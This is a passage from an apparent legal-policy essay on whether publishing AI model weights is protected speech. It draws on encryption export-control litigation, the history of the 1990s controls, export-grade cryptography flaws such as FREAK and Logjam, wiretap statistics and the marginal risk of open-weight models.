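| *Bernstein*, San Francisco trial court, 1996 and 1997 | Struck down licensing of encryption software | Persuasive only, and about rules since replaced |
| *Bernstein*, Ninth Circuit, 1999 | Upheld the 1997 ruling | Not a precedent, because the court had withdrawn it |
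| *Junger*, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Protected source code and sent the case back | Binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |

The Sixth Circuit's ruling that source code is protected speech was therefore binding on trial judges in Ohio but not in California, where much of the software industry was based. An author in California could cite that ruling and Patel's opinions, but trial judges there didn't have to follow them. No binding decision in either state held that requiring an export license for source code was unconstitutional.

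The Supreme Court had not ruled on computer code. Its general precedents, including *Freedman* and the Lakewood newspaper case, bound every court, but judges could still disagree about whether a license to export code was more like a film censor's approval or a building permit. There was even less precedent on object code, because the Ninth Circuit had declined to discuss whether the First Amendment protected it and the Sixth Circuit had ruled only on source code.

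## Whether publishing model weights is protected speech

*Bernstein* and *Junger* concerned source code. Model weights are more like object code, and the *Bernstein* panel expressed no opinion on object code. A developer who claims a First Amendment right to publish weights therefore has to persuade a court to extend those cases, of which only *Junger* is binding precedent.

Snuffle's source code took up less than four printed pages. Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion weights. Printed at eight characters per weight and 3,000 characters per page, they would fill about 2.7 billion pages. Reading them nonstop at a page a minute would take about 5,000 years.

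Judge Patel's first ruling for Bernstein gives publishers some support because she treated object code, like source code, as a language. She reasoned that the compiled program still contains the text of the source program. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, calls this a mistake that later courts have wisely avoided. Even if Patel was right, her reasoning doesn't fit weights well, because they have no human-written source text to contain.

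### Numbers that nobody reads

Rozenshtein's case against protection depends on how people use weights. Programmers show each other source code to explain ideas, but they pass on weights so that a computer can run the model. A very small model might have one line of code:

`y = w1*x1 + w2*x2 + b`

A programmer reading the code for a very small model can see that it multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds a constant. The weights and the constant might be 0.7312, −1.2045 and 0.0871, which make some sense once someone explains that the inputs are a borrower's income and missed payments. The billions of numbers in a language model come with no such labels, and even a skilled engineer has to run the model or analyze it by computer to learn anything from them.

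Researchers learn from weights, but Rozenshtein doesn't think that is enough to make them protected speech. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who criticized *Junger* soon after the decision: handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. Rozenshtein would protect code only when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. The *Junger* judges first decided that source code was protected and left the question of its function for a later stage, so he is partly arguing for a change in the law.

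Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes weights either, since an automated process produces them. They apply a Supreme Court test for expressive conduct, which requires that someone meant to convey a particular message and that viewers would probably understand it. Weights meet neither requirement. But as the *Junger* judges noted, the Court has not always required a clear message, so weights may still be protected even if they fail this test.

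### Weights as part of scientific exchange

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, and Mozilla led a joint comment to the Commerce Department, which was studying open weights. They warned that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". In a separate comment, CDT (2024) pointed out that outsiders can study an open model's components in more depth than a hosted model's.

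If a researcher finds that a certain kind of fine-tuning makes a model lie and publishes the altered weights, other researchers can run the same model and check her result. A paper describing the method would let them try to repeat the experiment, but they might get a slightly different model. Judge Fletcher gave a similar reason for protecting Snuffle: other cryptographers could compile and test the code.

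Rozenshtein replies that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model, not as a description of the world. That is true of most downloads but not of this researcher's. The scientific argument is strong for people who publish weights as part of their research, and it would support exempting them. It is weaker for a company that releases a frontier model as a product, even if some scientists download it.

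### Language models as collected speech

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) separates an AI system's algorithms, which tell a computer what to do, from its weights, which are data. In a language model, the data represent a huge collection of text that people wrote and the developer selected. He notes that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis concludes that restrictions on language models must pass strict scrutiny, which means the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

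Paradis does not think it matters that weights are unreadable. Nobody can read the marks on a CD, but a law against selling a song on CD would still restrict speech. A CD player reproduces what the musician recorded, though, while a language model mostly produces text that nobody wrote, which weakens the comparison. Paradis acknowledges this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive.

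His argument also fits some of a model's abilities better than others. He excludes models trained on Go moves or protein folding, which he would treat like other scientific data. But developers now train language models partly by having them attempt tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforcing the approaches that succeed. If a model learns to break into computers this way, that ability seems closer to skill at Go than to a selection of news transcripts.

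In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, Özden (2026) bases the case for protection on the developer's own message. Anthropic writes a constitution describing the values it wants its Claude models to have and uses it in training. In *303 Creative*, the Supreme Court treated custom wedding websites as their designer's pure speech even though she sold them. On this view, a model trained to reflect its developer's written values could also be the developer's expression. The argument is plausible for a model's character, but the government is more likely to be concerned about its skills. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the character away.

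Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Paradis. They think the First Amendment probably protects an AI system's algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not its weights. They compare the system to a skyscraper, whose architecture may be expressive although its elevator shafts are not. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, overstate their support from *Bernstein* by writing that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, when the panel left that question open. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also consider weights mainly functional and would treat sharing them as conduct.

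### The right to run a model

Users may also have speech rights. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, urged lawyers to move past "code is speech" and look for cases establishing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression.

Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because the game comes as object code, since players have a right to the game. A limit on sharing weights might likewise violate people's rights if it kept them from using a model. But he notes that most people use models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on a company's servers, without needing the weights.

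This reply works for someone who wants help drafting a speech, but it is less convincing for a journalist who can't send confidential documents to an outside company, or a novelist whose hosted model refuses to write a violent scene. Hosted access can also disappear, as it did for Fable 5's users in June. Still, these users could run any open-weight model the government had not restricted, and the best of those are only months behind the frontier. A user who objected to a narrow restriction would have to show what she could not say or learn with the remaining models.

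### From DVDs to printed guns

Later court cases about code have mostly involved programs and files that do something the government wants to prevent. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Eric Corley had posted the program online as both source code and object code. A federal copyright law banned distributing such programs.

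The judges distinguished between types of code by whom the programmer is addressing. Instructions to a computer are never protected. Communication with an ordinary user through a program may or may not be protected, and it gains no protection merely because the user has to click something before the program runs. Code that one programmer shares with another is protected. This includes object code, because a trained person can get information from it.

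*Corley* is the best appellate authority for people who want to publish weights, but the defendant lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban because it targeted the program's ability to decrypt DVDs, not any information the program conveyed to people. A developer could lose for the same reason even if a judge agreed that *Corley* covers weights.

The longest-running dispute is over files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the State Department made Defense Distributed, a Texas company, take its files offline under the munitions rules that had once covered encryption. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the restriction while the case continued. The two sides settled in 2018, but New Jersey's attorney general then threatened to sue the company, and the state made it a crime to give such files to residents who were not licensed gun manufacturers,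 as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, unanimously dismissed Defense Distributed's challenge to the New Jersey law. The opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) holds that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code". Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas.

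Judge Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score that the Sixth Circuit had used in *Junger*, because playing or writing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She thought the gun files were more like navigational charts, which other courts had treated as technical tools even though they contain information. She also rejected the company's argument that all information is speech.

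Krause listed several facts for judges to consider. Applied to the weights of a large language model, they mostly favor the government.

| What a judge considers | Weights of a large language model |
|---|---|
| Technical nature of the code | Numbers for a computer to process, closer to object code than source code |
| How people use it | Most run or fine-tune the model; some researchers study it |
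| Who is communicating with whom | Usually a developer with anonymous users and their machines; sometimes one researcher with another |
| Purpose | Mainly to perform tasks |
| What it communicates | Very little to a reader; possibly the developer's choices, once someone runs the model |

The company lost because it never explained in its complaint which files could program a printer or what ideas they expressed, and it declined a chance to add those facts. It did say that the files were "mere information stores" that could not run by themselves, which is also true of weights, but the judges didn't decide whether that mattered. A laboratory that described its research, its intended readers and how they would study the weights would have a better chance. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even reads the decision as improving technology companies'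 chances of winning protection for expressive code.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to take the case and decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more", or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of December 2, the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. Even if the company won on that question, open-weight developers would still have to show that weights are communicative.

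### Outputs are a separate question

A model's answers may be protected even if its weights are not. People can read an answer, and the First Amendment protects readers and listeners as well as speakers. Mark and Scher think it probably protects text that people create with a language model, although they would not protect the weights. Salib argues that an answer is nobody's speech, because neither the user nor the developer thought of or endorsed it. He would still give AI weaker protection as a tool for speaking and listening, much as the law protects loudspeakers.

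A law banning AI answers that criticize the president would almost certainly be unconstitutional, whether or not model weights are protected speech. A restriction on publishing weights does not ban any particular answer, and the developer could still provide the same answers by running the model on its own servers.

As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. The closest ruling that year involved a California law that requires AI developers to post a summary of their training data. On March 4, federal judge Jesus Bernal denied a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block the law, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reports. The case is about whether the government can force a company to disclose information, not whether it can stop one from publishing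 a model. Bernal also said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later, according to Lawfare, and the company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

### A license to publish weights

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a license to publish the weights of any model that, with its safeguards off, can break into a simulated company network without human help. A Commerce Department office tests each model and can refuse a license if publication would harm "national security interests". The law sets no deadline for the office's decision and doesn't let applicants go to court. An American laboratory applies to publish a model that can break into the simulated network, about five months before any foreign developer is likely to publish an equally capable one.

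The law is hypothetical, but the federal government may already have something like it for some models. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* that the administration had not published its framework as of October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

If a judge treats model weights as speech and the license requirement as a prior restraint, the laboratory wins without anyone having to decide how dangerous its model is. The requirement would fail because the licensing office has almost unlimited discretion, can delay indefinitely and never has to defend a refusal in court. The court in *Bernstein* found the same defects in the encryption rules.

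Congress could fix the procedure, but the government would still need a good enough reason to refuse a license. *Freedman* involved a film board looking for obscenity, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. There is no established category of unprotected weights, although Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein suggest that dangerous AI capabilities could fall under existing exceptions for speech that is part of a crime or that helps foreign terrorists. Mark and Scher warn that a judge might also consider the license content-based, because officials would be testing what the model writes. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny, as it has in earlier national security cases, including one in 2010 about Americans who wanted to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups.

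An outright ban on publication would be harder to defend. In 1979 a trial judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. In the Pentagon Papers case, justices required a threat of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The government would have trouble showing that a model five months ahead of its foreign rivals poses such a threat, unless it had strong evidence of what people would do with the model in those months.

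The government has a much better chance under intermediate scrutiny, the test in *Junger* and *Corley*. Preventing break-ins is an important interest. The law applies to the model because of what it can do, as the copyright law in *Corley* applied to a program because it could unlock DVDs. The government would have test results showing a real danger, and the restriction would keep the ability from becoming widely available for about five months.

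The result could be different for a model that was no better at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download. Refusing a license for such a model would do little to reduce the harm, and the *Junger* judges said a rule must reduce it directly and materially. Foreign availability would therefore matter to the constitutional argument. Congress could avoid the problem by raising the licensing threshold whenever someone published a better model, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for closed weights.

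Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein consider intermediate scrutiny fairly easy for the government to pass. They applied it to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have kept developers from releasing some dangerous models, and concluded that courts should uphold the bill. The governor vetoed it, so no court tested their view. They compare such a law to a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which is valid even if protesters can't burn effigies for a while. They say officials would violate the First Amendment if they rejected applications without reading them or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

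If publishing weights is simply conduct, the government only has to show that the law is reasonable. It could probably refuse a license even for a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, by arguing that American developers shouldn't add to the supply of such models. A laboratory that published weights as a protest against AI regulation would get some First Amendment protection, but Rozenshtein thinks the government could still win under a test similar to intermediate scrutiny. Officials still could not refuse a license because they disliked a model's politics.

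The laboratory might have other arguments. Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency licenses AI models, so a Commerce Department rule based on existing law would be more vulnerable in court than this statute. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

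### Building in the safeguards anyway

Vagle thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but he proposes that Congress include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing them, without waiting for the courts to settle the question. Mark and Scher list what courts have required: the *Freedman* safeguards and clear standards for approving or refusing a license.

In this example, Congress could replace "national security interests" with a published test and a threshold score. The office could have 30 days to decide. If it refused, it would have to prove in court within another 60 days that the model exceeds the threshold and that no equally capable model is already public.

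| How a judge treats publishing weights | The law as first written | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, under the prior-restraint test | Fails because of its procedure | Passes on procedure, but the government must still justify the restriction |
| Speech, under intermediate scrutiny | Probably valid for a model well ahead of foreign open weights, doubtful for others | Stronger, because it no longer covers models with a public equal |
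| Conduct | Probably valid | Probably valid, and the laboratory gets a deadline and a hearing |

The safeguards would therefore help the government most if a court rejected its position that weights aren't speech. Some might prove unnecessary, since Mark and Scher note that courts don't require all of them for a content-neutral rule, but Congress can't know in advance whether a judge will treat the license as content-neutral.

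They also have drawbacks. The government would have to explain in court why a model is dangerous. Clinton said in 1996 that the government couldn't do this for encryption without exposing classified information. A judge could examine classified evidence privately, but the laboratory would then struggle to answer it.

Deadlines are harder to set for weights than they were for encryption products in 2000, when a company could start selling to private buyers if officials let 30 days pass. If a laboratory could publish its weights whenever officials missed a deadline, nobody could undo a mistaken release. Congress could instead bar publication until a judge ruled, but if officials took 30 days and the court took 60, a laboratory with a five-month lead would lose three months of it even if it won its case.

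## Which pressures ended the encryption controls, and what the controls had achieved

Courts, Congress, foreign competitors and the security agencies were all putting pressure on encryption policy in 1999, so timing alone doesn't show which of them ended the controls. The terms on which the government relaxed the controls give some evidence. If the courts had forced the change, the administration would probably have freed source code first, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish it. If lost sales had forced it, retail products and business customers would probably have come first. If the security agencies had shaped it, the government would probably have kept the parts of the policy that helped them collect intelligence.

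| Period | Courts | Congress and foreign competition | Relaxations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Karn loses in March; Judge Patel rules for Bernstein in April and December | Members introduce the first bills | Commerce takes over licensing; 56-bit products allowed from January 1997 if the maker plans key recovery |
| 1997 | Patel strikes down the Commerce rules in August | House committees split over the SAFE Act; a survey lists 656 foreign products | Home-banking software |
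| 1998 | Judge Gwin rules against Junger in July | Wassenaar members agree on common limits in December | 56-bit products and sales to banks in September; insurers, health care and online merchants in December |
| January to September 1999 | Ninth Circuit rules for Bernstein in May | 257 House members sponsor SAFE; a survey lists 805 foreign products | Any key length for private buyers, announced September 16 |
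| October 1999 to January 2000 | Ninth Circuit has withdrawn its ruling to rehear the case | Companies and privacy groups criticize the draft rule | Public source code, added in the January 14 rule |
| February to October 2000 | Sixth Circuit rules for Junger in April | European Union frees most encryption exports in June | Exports to the EU and eight other countries, without the 30-day wait |

### What the lawsuits can explain

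Patel ruled against the licensing system in 1996 and again in 1997, and both times the administration kept public source code under license. Its relaxations over the next two years were for banks, insurers and online merchants, and did not help a mathematician who wanted to post a program. The September 1999 announcement, four months after Bernstein won in the Ninth Circuit, still did not settle the status of public source code. The ACLU, which represented Junger, complained in a press release that day, *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules*, that the policy did not clearly address the work of researchers and academics, so the court cases would continue.

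The government had also known for years that parts of its munitions rules might be unconstitutional. In September 1995 Bernstein's lawyers filed Justice Department memos, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that warned of this. According to EFF's index of the case, one memo advised that the State Department, "not the courts", should narrow the rules. Legal doubt was evidently not enough to make officials narrow them.

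The lawsuits explain the January 2000 clause on public source code much better. The new rule came out two months before the Ninth Circuit was scheduled to hear argument in Bernstein's case on March 21. In their 2002 article *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and the cybersecurity scholar Susan Landau write that the government feared the Supreme Court would strike down the controls on source code, and was delighted when the case went away. Criticism of the draft rule may also have played a part, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the litigation because privacy groups were behind both.

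Diffie and Landau suggest another reason for freeing source code. The controls were designed for finished products, each made and shipped by an identifiable company. By the late 1990s, loose groups of programmers in many countries were writing software together and posting the source code. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. Officials might have given up on controlling public source code even without a lawsuit.

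EFF's claim that Bernstein's case changed the regulations is therefore plausible for public source code, but much weaker for the commercial products that made up most of what the government freed from export controls.

### Sales, Congress and the election

The government relaxed the controls first for banks, then for other large business customers and then for retail products, an order that fits the commercial explanation well. But companies had complained since the early 1990s, so their complaints alone do not explain why the administration gave way in 1999. Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, give most weight to the internet, which created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. By then a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

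Foreign competition most clearly set the timing of US decisions after the main retreat. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close trading partners. On July 17 the United States announced similar treatment for the same countries. The growth in foreign encryption products between 1997 and 1999 had no such immediate effect, but it gave companies and their allies in Congress a good argument against the controls.

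Pressure from Congress helps explain why the administration acted in September 1999. All five House committees considering the SAFE Act had finished their work on it by late July. Diffie and Landau think the administration changed the rules itself to avoid losing control of them to a new law. But they make the bill sound closer to passage than it was, since two of the five committees' versions would have strengthened the president's power over exports.

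The journalist Declan McCullagh doubted this explanation at the time, pointing out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that opponents could block the bill in the Senate and that Clinton had threatened to veto it. SAFE had 257 sponsors, fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto in a full House. A veto would still have been awkward for Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. But McCullagh thought technology executives cared more about internet taxes and liability for the Year 2000 computer bug than about encryption. Attorney General Janet Reno recalled about two meetings with Gore on encryption, which proves little either way.

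Privacy groups claim some of the credit too. New America describes a sustained campaign by these groups, companies and technologists, and Peter Swire, the White House's privacy counselor, presented the new policy as support for privacy. Yet the 1998 relaxations had done little for individual users, as the groups complained. Their influence is easier to see in the bill that Clinton proposed alongside the new policy. An early draft would have let investigators search for encryption keys without telling the suspect at the time. Privacy advocates denounced this, and the administration dropped it.

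### Why the security agencies accepted the change

Officials gave a different account when they announced the policy. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre said that his department had written the first draft of the new strategy. When a reporter asked whether corporations had pressed the administration into it, Hamre said no and denied that it was a relaxation at all. Officials have reason to deny making a concession, so his denial is weak evidence.

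Hamre's account of what he had refused to give up is more useful. He objected to the bills in Congress because they would have removed the technical review before export and the reports afterward, both of which the new policy kept. When a reporter asked why sales to foreign governments still needed licenses, Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre said, "Because we insisted on it."

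He also said that reports on where products had gone would help the agencies develop tools to "stay ahead of the problem". Companies would have to submit real technical details for review, he said, because too many had been sending marketing material. Hamre expected to need a large research program, and CIOL reported that Clinton would ask Congress for $500 million for the NSA.

In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) call the rule a clever compromise. It suited American eavesdroppers, whose main targets were national communication systems, because it kept equipment for protecting large networks out of the retail category. Foreign governments therefore still needed a license to buy that equipment.

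The agencies had other reasons to accept looser controls. The military wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would have strong encryption only if companies could also sell it abroad. The government had also publicly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles, so its proposals moved toward what police needed, which was access to one suspect's messages under a court order. Diffie and Landau argue that these proposals did little for agencies that intercepted foreign traffic in bulk, which therefore became less vocal in support. Landau (2014), in *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure*, adds that the NSA supported loosening the controls in the late 1990s, and that its defensive branch had begun helping to secure civilian networks somewhat earlier.

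McCullagh also offered two explanations that were more suspicious of the government. Codebreakers may have expected to get around strong encryption by exploiting software bugs. The requests for money fit this explanation, as does a clause in Clinton's bill that would have let prosecutors keep their decryption methods secret in court. Alternatively, officials might use the technical review to press companies into building back doors. A former NSA analyst called that likely, but McCullagh had no example of it happening under the new policy.

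It is hard to tell whether the security agencies willingly accepted the new policy or got the best terms they could because they expected to lose. In July 1999 Reno had warned Congress about criminals using commercial encryption, and at the September briefing she conceded that the new policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use it. The agencies would have fought for the same review, reports and licenses in either case. The best evidence of willing acceptance came after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress backed him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

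On this evidence, internet commerce and the bills in Congress best explain why the administration relaxed the controls in 1999, and the security agencies' demands explain much of what it kept. The lawsuits probably contributed to the clause on public source code. Foreign products mattered mainly because they made the other complaints more credible.

### What the controls delayed

The controls may have limited the use of strong encryption abroad even though PGP and hundreds of foreign products were available there. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 foreign companies look for strong encryption and buy it in Germany, while the other 950 use whatever came with their American software. The controls have failed with the 50 but may still be keeping the messages of the 950 readable.

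Being able to read ordinary companies' traffic was useful even if the most careful targets had their own encryption. Supporters of the controls argued that drug cartels would still have to deal with banks and airlines, whose systems investigators might be able to read.

Widespread encryption makes bulk interception much harder, even if the keys are only 40 bits long. Diffie and Landau explain that an eavesdropper has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. A machine as fast as EFF's DES Cracker would need about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key. An agency that scanned 100,000 messages a second, 5 percent of them encrypted, would need 30,000 of these machines to keep up. If only one message in 10,000 were encrypted, it would need 60, and the encryption itself would mark those messages as interesting.

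The strongest argument that the controls worked is that they discouraged American companies from building encryption into ordinary products, so agencies could read most traffic without having to break any encryption. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, still write that the policy, which lasted fifty years, "succeeded for forty of those years". That count is generous, because for much of that time almost nobody outside the military wanted encryption.

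It is unclear how much the controls delayed the spread of encryption in the 1990s. Writing in 2000 or later, Diffie and Landau still described the encrypted share of the world's communications as minuscule. They blamed technical difficulty and high upfront cost as well as political opposition. If use stayed low after the controls ended, the controls cannot have been the only obstacle, although products designed under the old rules may have taken years to replace. The value of the delay is even harder to judge, because the intelligence it preserved is secret.

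### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The controls also did harm that nobody measured until 15 years after they were relaxed. In the mid-1990s, engineers designing the protocols that secure websites had to include a weak mode for foreign users. Browsers and servers kept supporting that mode long after the law stopped requiring it.

In March 2015 researchers announced an attack on this leftover mode, called FREAK. Karthikeyan Bhargavan discovered it with colleagues at INRIA, the institute where Damien Doligez had broken Netscape's export encryption 20 years earlier. It works as follows:

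1. A browser contacts a website and lists the kinds of encryption it can use.
2. An attacker on the same network changes the list so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
3. The server replies with a 512-bit RSA key. RSA is a public-key method whose keys are products of two large prime numbers, so they have to be much longer than the keys discussed so far. An attacker can break a 512-bit one by finding the two primes.
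4. The browser should reject the weak key because it never asked for one, but a bug makes it accept.
5. The attacker, having broken the key, can read and alter the traffic.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade RSA. On the day of the announcement, these made up 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates and 26.3 percent of all secure web servers. Among the million most popular domains, the figure was 9.6 percent. Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android all had the bug. A week later, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still accepted the weak keys.

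Operators fixed the servers quickly once people knew about the flaw. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) reports that the share of trusted servers still vulnerable fell to 6.5 percent in that first week and to 1.8 percent by March 2016. It estimates that breaking one server's export key cost about $100.

A related attack, Logjam, followed in 2015. It targets Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets a browser and a server agree on a secret key over an open connection. Both sides use a shared prime number, which the export rules had limited to 512 bits. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reported that 8.4 percent of the million most popular domains and 3.4 percent of secure servers with trusted certificates were vulnerable. Most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers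 could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. The protocol gave the browser no way to detect that the server was using the export mode, so the attack worked without a browser bug.

In 2016 a third attack, DROWN, exploited export-grade encryption in an even older protocol. Adrian reports that 33 percent of secure web servers were vulnerable when researchers announced it.

These figures measure exposure, not how many people criminals or spies attacked. Programmers share the blame for writing the bugs, and server operators for leaving the old modes switched on. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before engineers designed the protocol. The export limits were meant to keep foreigners' messages readable, but 15 years later they were endangering Americans who used the Senate's website.

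Adrian and colleagues also found signs that intelligence agencies had coped with stronger encryption. They estimated that a government could afford to break a few widely used 1,024-bit primes and so read traffic on many private corporate networks. Leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having done this but did not prove it.

### Encrypted wiretaps after 2000

Reno's warning was mainly about police, who lacked the NSA's resources. Since 2000, the federal courts have counted the wiretaps that ran into encryption. Through 2011, investigators met encryption in only 109 cases, and it stopped them in none, according to The Verge's *Government wiretaps were foiled by encryption for the first time in 2012*. The later figures in the table come from The Washington Times (2016), the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder's *Warranted Wiretapping*, and the 2024 and 2025 wiretap reports from U.S. Courts.

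| Year | State and federal wiretaps that met encryption | Not deciphered |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2011, total | 109 | 0 |
| 2012 | 15 | 4 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

Encryption affected 0.3 percent of authorized wiretaps in 2015 and 30 percent in 2025. The number of encrypted wiretaps fell after 2024, but the total number of wiretaps fell too, so the decline is not a sign that criminals gave up encryption.

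Reno was therefore right that criminals would use more encryption, but the increase took more than a decade to appear in the wiretap counts. Zuckerman Spaeder links it to encrypted messaging and calling. The end of the controls allowed American companies to sell such services worldwide, but it did not cause anyone to build or use them.

The counts are central to a continuing dispute over lawful access, meaning a guaranteed way for investigators with a court order to read encrypted data. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used the counts, which were still tiny, to argue that officials were exaggerating. The FBI official Amy Hess had already rejected this reasoning. She said that agents who expect a suspect to use encryption do not seek a wiretap, so the case is never counted (quoted in The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely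 Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories*, 2015). Her objection is reasonable, but she did not estimate how many cases were missing.

The counts could also overstate the damage. Investigators who can't decipher a wiretap may still learn who called whom, and they may solve the case with other evidence. Police reported 5,633 arrests from wiretaps in 2025, slightly more than the year before, although courts had authorized 24 percent fewer wiretaps. The reports don't include the number of investigations that failed because of encryption.

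Opponents of lawful access cite FREAK and Logjam as a warning about what happens when governments require weaker security. Adrian acknowledges that export-grade encryption was not a back door, because it gave the government no special key and anyone with enough computing power could break it. Supporters of lawful access can reply that a well-guarded key would be safer than a short key. But the export modes caused harm because engineers badly implemented the complicated protocols that included them, and a system for storing and releasing keys would also add complexity.

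## How the harms of encryption and of capable AI models differ

When a drug dealer encrypts his phone calls, the police lose evidence, but he still has to sell the drugs himself. A capable AI model can do part of the criminal's work. If an extortionist uses one to search a hospital's software for flaws, it may find a way in that he would never have found himself, and the hospital's patients suffer as a result. The US government mainly risked losing access to information when it relaxed its encryption controls, but leaving a dangerous model uncontrolled may also lead to more attacks.

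### Hard cases for this contrast

Encryption can contribute to violence. A terrorist cell that plans a bombing in encrypted messages may succeed because investigators could not read them, and the victims would be third parties, like the hospital's patients. Attorney General Reno expected this kind of harm in 1999, and investigators failed to decipher 486 wiretaps in 2025. But encryption helps the cell only by keeping investigators from stopping it. The bombers still need explosives and the skill to use them, and the police can still turn to informants, searches and records of who called whom.

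Ransomware is a harder case because the encryption itself does the damage. Criminals break into a company's computers, encrypt its files and demand money for the key. If they used a 40-bit key, a victim with a machine as fast as EFF's DES Cracker could recover the files in seconds, so the crime depends on strong encryption. Export controls could hardly have prevented it, since criminals need only a short program that anyone can copy. Encryption also doesn't help them break into the computers, which they must do first.

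AI models can help criminals carry out attacks. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) described a criminal group that had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The software's code looked correct to ordinary scanning tools, according to The Next Web, and the criminals were planning a mass attack. Google found out in time and worked with the software's maker to prevent it. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

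The software's maker could have run the same search before the criminals did. AI therefore helps both attackers and defenders, and whether publishing a model makes people less safe depends on what each side could already do without it.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Suppose 100 would-be attackers each try to break into a test network. Five succeed with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools, 20 with the best AI models they can already get, and 22 with a new open-weight model whose safeguards have been removed. The decision to publish the new model should depend on the 2 successes it adds beyond the existing AI models, not the 17 it adds beyond the search engine and ordinary tools.

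The risk added by a new open-weight model has to be measured against what attackers can already use. A hosted model may be just as good at hacking, but its developer can refuse requests and close accounts. If only 10 of the 100 attackers get past those defenses, publishing an equally able model could add a good deal of risk. The baseline also differs between attackers. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state such as China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones.

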